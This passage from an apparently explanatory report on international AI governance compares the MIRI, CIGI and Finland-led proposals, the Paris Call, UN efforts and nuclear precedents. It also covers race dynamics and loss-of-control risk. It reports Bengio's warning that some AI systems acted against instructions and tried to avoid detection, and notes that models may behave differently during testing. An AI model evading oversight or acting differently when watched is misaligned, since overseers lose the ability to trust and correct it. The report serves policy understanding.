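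The American result is fragile. "Robustness" appears in only 15 of the windows from the American texts, about as many as a single use of the word would produce, while "health" appears in 975 of the European windows. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so it no longer represents American policy. Guo and Zhang also note that written policy can differ from what officials do.

The study goes too far in arguing that different definitions of safety undermine the idea of a contest over a single asset, because two governments can define safety differently and still compete for the same computer chips. It also did not measure whether officials wanted to protect humanity or the nation.

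It does suggest that an international authority should avoid depending on a shared definition of safety. Inspectors from any country can count chips or measure how much computing a company uses. One of the main treaty proposals takes roughly this approach.

### Three proposals for an international body

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, published a draft agreement in November 2025. It would create a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do so safely. Members would ban training any AI model with more than 10^24 calculations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers think OpenAI used to train its 2023 model, GPT-4. The ban would stop work that leading companies already do, but people could keep using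 existing models.

To enforce this limit, members would keep all but the smallest groups of advanced AI chips in places that inspectors could monitor. They would also ban research that could make superintelligence easier to build or the agreement harder to check.

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposed a framework convention in 2024. Governments would first agree on broad aims, such as sharing AI's benefits and reducing its global risks, and negotiate detailed protocols later. The ozone and climate treaties began this way.

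In September 2026 the leaders or foreign ministers of twenty countries and the president of the European Commission endorsed the third proposal, published as the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Frontier models are the most capable AI systems of their time. The signatories asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, help verify that countries follow them and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

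| | MIRI draft | CIGI convention | Institution in the President of Finland's statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares a danger | The agreement names superintelligence as the danger, and a technical body updates the limits | Governments, as they negotiate each protocol | Crossing a capability threshold brings states together, but nobody yet has the job of setting it |
| How decisions are made | A council of member states oversees the technical body | By negotiation among members | No voting rule |
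| How compliance is checked | Chip tracking, inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers | Left mainly to protocols | Verification and independent testing, with no details |
| What enforcement follows | Sanctions, and in the last resort sabotage or military action | Left mainly to protocols | None |
| How a state may leave | With a year's notice, while helping to show that it cannot build what the agreement bans | Usually on notice in treaties of this kind | No rule, because there are no duties yet |

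Only MIRI's draft is meant to take priority over national security. A member country could not exceed the draft's computing limits even if its military wanted a better model. This is close to the threshold priority described in the earlier weapons example, with the threshold set at a fixed amount of computing.

Even this draft leaves enforcement to the states. MIRI bases the use of force partly on the right of self-defence, reasoning that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every country. Members could therefore act even against a country that had never joined. But a government that bombed a foreign data centre would be relying on its own armed forces and its own judgement of the threat. If the data centre belonged to a nuclear power, the strike could start the kind of war that an authority over threats to humanity is supposed to prevent.

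The exit rule has a similar weakness. A departing state would have to show that it cannot build superintelligence, which is stricter than the three months' notice required by the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. But a government that leaves because it fears for its survival is unlikely to give up its chips first. The other members would then have to choose between letting it leave and attacking it.

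The CIGI convention and the institution in the leaders' statement would only coordinate states at first. A protocol could later create binding powers, but the countries with the most advanced AI would have to accept it. When Finland published the statement, leaders or ministers from twenty countries had endorsed it, but none were from the five permanent members of the Security Council.

### Human control, but no one to enforce it

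The main UN bodies for AI gather evidence and hold discussions, but they cannot order a government to do anything. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In July 2026, on the day the first Dialogue opened in Geneva, the panel warned in a preliminary report that safeguards were not keeping up with AI, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres pointed out that 111 of the participating countries had never joined an international discussion of AI before, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

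Guterres went further at a summit in Barbados on November 23, 2026, when he asked governments to begin talks on a common framework with shared safety measures, testing methods and independent oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted the framework developed within a year. He argued that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body in which the whole world is represented. But he said its institutions were not equipped for the shift of power from states to a few companies, and he was due to leave office at the end of December.

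A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes his four "guardrails": people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check those risks, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

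Burnham's warning has most of the elements of a macrosecuritising move. Burnham, an official with the standing to be heard, described a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, supported the warning. The institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

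Burnham's proposal gives nobody the power to decide whether a particular AI system is under control, or to stop a country that says it is, even though its central principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", sounds like strict priority. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States, China or Russia could keep any such power out of the compact.

### The Paris Call and the countries that stayed out

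The most detailed text of late 2026 is the Paris Call, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on November 9. In the version that the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), AI companies promise to build mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training. Developers also commit to safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and companies and governments agree to share information about serious incidents. The signatories agree only to explore whether a new international mechanism would help with reporting incidents.

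The list of signatories grew quickly. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed six countries and ten companies. The Dutch ministry listed nine countries, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. By the Barbados summit, Macron spoke of 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders. Stanciuc reports that the American Treasury secretary joined the discussions, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

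Macron told the Barbados summit that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles before selling in a market. Such a rule would resemble the trade measures that drew countries into the ozone treaty. It could influence American companies that want European customers, but it would have little effect on a secret military project that sells nothing.

The American government objects to international control more than to safety measures. In February 2025 it refused to sign a much vaguer declaration at an AI summit in Paris, as did Britain. In September 2026 Trump brought together several top executives, who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). That month the Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said rapid progress was no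 reason to pause (Shang and Tan, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026).

China speaks more warmly about cooperation. At the same meeting, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025, and its authorities issued a new framework for managing AI risks at home in September 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*). But supporting cooperation does not commit China to letting foreign inspectors into its data centres, and it did not sign even the voluntary Paris Call.

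Russia's position was the clearest. Its deputy ambassador told the Council that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, and that international talks should work by consensus. This would rule out an authority that could bind a state against its will.

Very few actors are therefore in a position to enable action by accepting a warning that AI threatens humanity. Guterres pointed out in Barbados that the ability to turn AI into a weapon is concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies. Many other governments have accepted the warning in some form, but they cannot authorize anyone to inspect American or Chinese laboratories.

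### Where the nuclear comparison helps

Like the atomic bomb, the most capable AI models depend on a physical input that can be tracked, which makes them easier to control. Training them takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which are hard to make. A single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the most advanced machines for printing the chips' circuits. Large data centres also use as much electricity as a city, so they are difficult to hide. Inspectors could therefore count and track chips, as they would have tracked uranium under the atomic plan of 1946.

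The planners of 1946 wanted inspectors to be able to work without guessing what a government intended, and a limit on computing would also allow this. Inspectors who found a training run above the limit would not have to decide whether it was meant for medicine or war.

The comparison fails in other respects. Anyone who steals a finished AI model can copy it as easily as any other file, which is impossible with uranium. Running a model also takes far less computing than training it. Some developers let anyone download their models, and the signatories of the Paris Call acknowledged that users can then remove the safeguards. Inspectors could stop the next dangerous model but could not recall one already on thousands of computers.

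The computing needed for a given level of AI keeps falling as researchers find better methods, whereas the uranium needed for a bomb can't fall very far because there is a physical minimum. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 10^27 calculations and a treaty sets the limit at 10^24, a thousandth of that amount. If researchers halve the computing needed every year, the limit will stop working after about ten years. If AI helps them halve it every four months, the limit will last just over three years.

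MIRI's draft bans some research for this reason. But a new method may exist only in a few people's heads or on one laptop, so inspectors would need much more intrusive powers to find it than to count chips. Those powers could turn a narrow authority into the kind of planetary surveillance that Hobson and Corry fear.

Unlike uranium, an AI model may also behave differently during testing. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, told the Security Council that some systems had acted against instructions and tried to avoid detection. An authority that relied only on capability tests might therefore miss a dangerous model.

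### A race that both sides could lose

The most important difference from the bomb may be that a country's own AI could destroy it. Governments have worried about accidents with their nuclear weapons, but a bomb does not pursue aims of its own. If a superintelligence could escape its makers' control, even the country that built it first might be destroyed.

Suppose two governments are racing to build advanced AI, and each has an even chance of winning if control of the AI isn't lost. One of them values winning at 100, losing at −60, and a loss of control that destroys both countries at −1,000. It values an agreement that both sides keep at 0. Without a loss of control, racing is worth 20 to this government, the average of 100 and −60. If the race has a 10% chance of ending in a loss of control, racing is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 1,000, or −82, so the government would do much better under the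 agreement.

But if it stops alone, it will certainly lose the race, and its rival's system could still destroy both countries. With the same 10% risk, stopping alone is worth 0.9 × (−60) − 0.1 × 1,000, or −154, which is much worse than racing. Stopping alone would be better only if it cut the risk of disaster to about 2%, perhaps because the rival no longer felt hurried.

These figures are invented, but they show why a leader can sincerely warn that AI might destroy humanity and still refuse to slow down. The choice also depends heavily on the size of the risk. If the government thinks the chance of losing control is only 1%, racing is worth about 10, and it will prefer racing to the agreement. American and Chinese officials would therefore need evidence of the risk that they both trust, and the UN panel could help provide it without giving orders to anyone.

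### A binding authority or ordinary regulation?

The case for a binding authority is that national rules apply only within a country's borders. If a single laboratory could cause a disaster everywhere, careful regulation in Europe would not protect Europeans from a reckless project elsewhere. A company or government has the most to gain from breaking a voluntary promise when it is about to overtake its rivals, which is also when the promise is most needed. The British institute's warning strengthens the case, because if nobody can show that safety methods will work on more powerful systems, waiting for proof of danger could mean acting too late.

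An authority strong enough to stop every dangerous AI project would need intrusive powers over one of the world's most useful technologies. It might set its limits too low and delay new medicines, or leave the leading countries in permanent control. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. A coalition led by the United States and China would probably give them less say, even if it made people safer.

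Supporters of ordinary regulation, including Leicht, want civilian officials and legislatures to deal with AI in public. Guterres has similarly argued that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments made companies answer for their safety. Regulators could require tests before release, make companies report accidents and let victims sue for damages. They could start with companies in their own countries, without waiting for a treaty.

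Mottley suggested another form of national control, a "kill switch" that would let governments that buy AI services cut off a company's models in an emergency. This would give a small country some protection against a faulty or hacked service at home, but none against a disaster that began abroad.

Aviation and medicine are also easier to regulate than frontier AI. Most of their failures kill a limited number of people, so regulators have been able to learn a great deal from crashes and clinical trials. Regulators might not get a second chance after a catastrophic loss of control over AI. Ordinary regulation suits the many AI uses whose failures people can survive and correct, but it is a weaker answer to superintelligence.

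Narrow agreements could cover some of the gap. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed to the Security Council that countries start with rules they can all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. In November 2024 Biden and President Xi Jinping of China had already agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. As in the biological weapons treaty of 1972, neither side gave up anything it badly wanted. The agreement was a statement with no provision for inspections, but it showed that the two rivals can recognise a common danger from AI.

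The next step could be an agreement between the United States and China to limit the largest training runs and let each country's inspectors count the other's chips. Each government could enforce the limit on its own companies, so the inspectors would not need an army. Other countries could join later and vote on changes to the limits. Either government could still leave, but the inspections would probably give the other some warning.

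Domestic regulators could not fill the same role, because their powers usually don't cover national security. Even the EU's AI Act, one of the strictest AI laws in the world, exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Under the Act, a regulator may be able to take an unsafe chatbot off the market, but it could not stop a defence ministry from building a far more dangerous military system.
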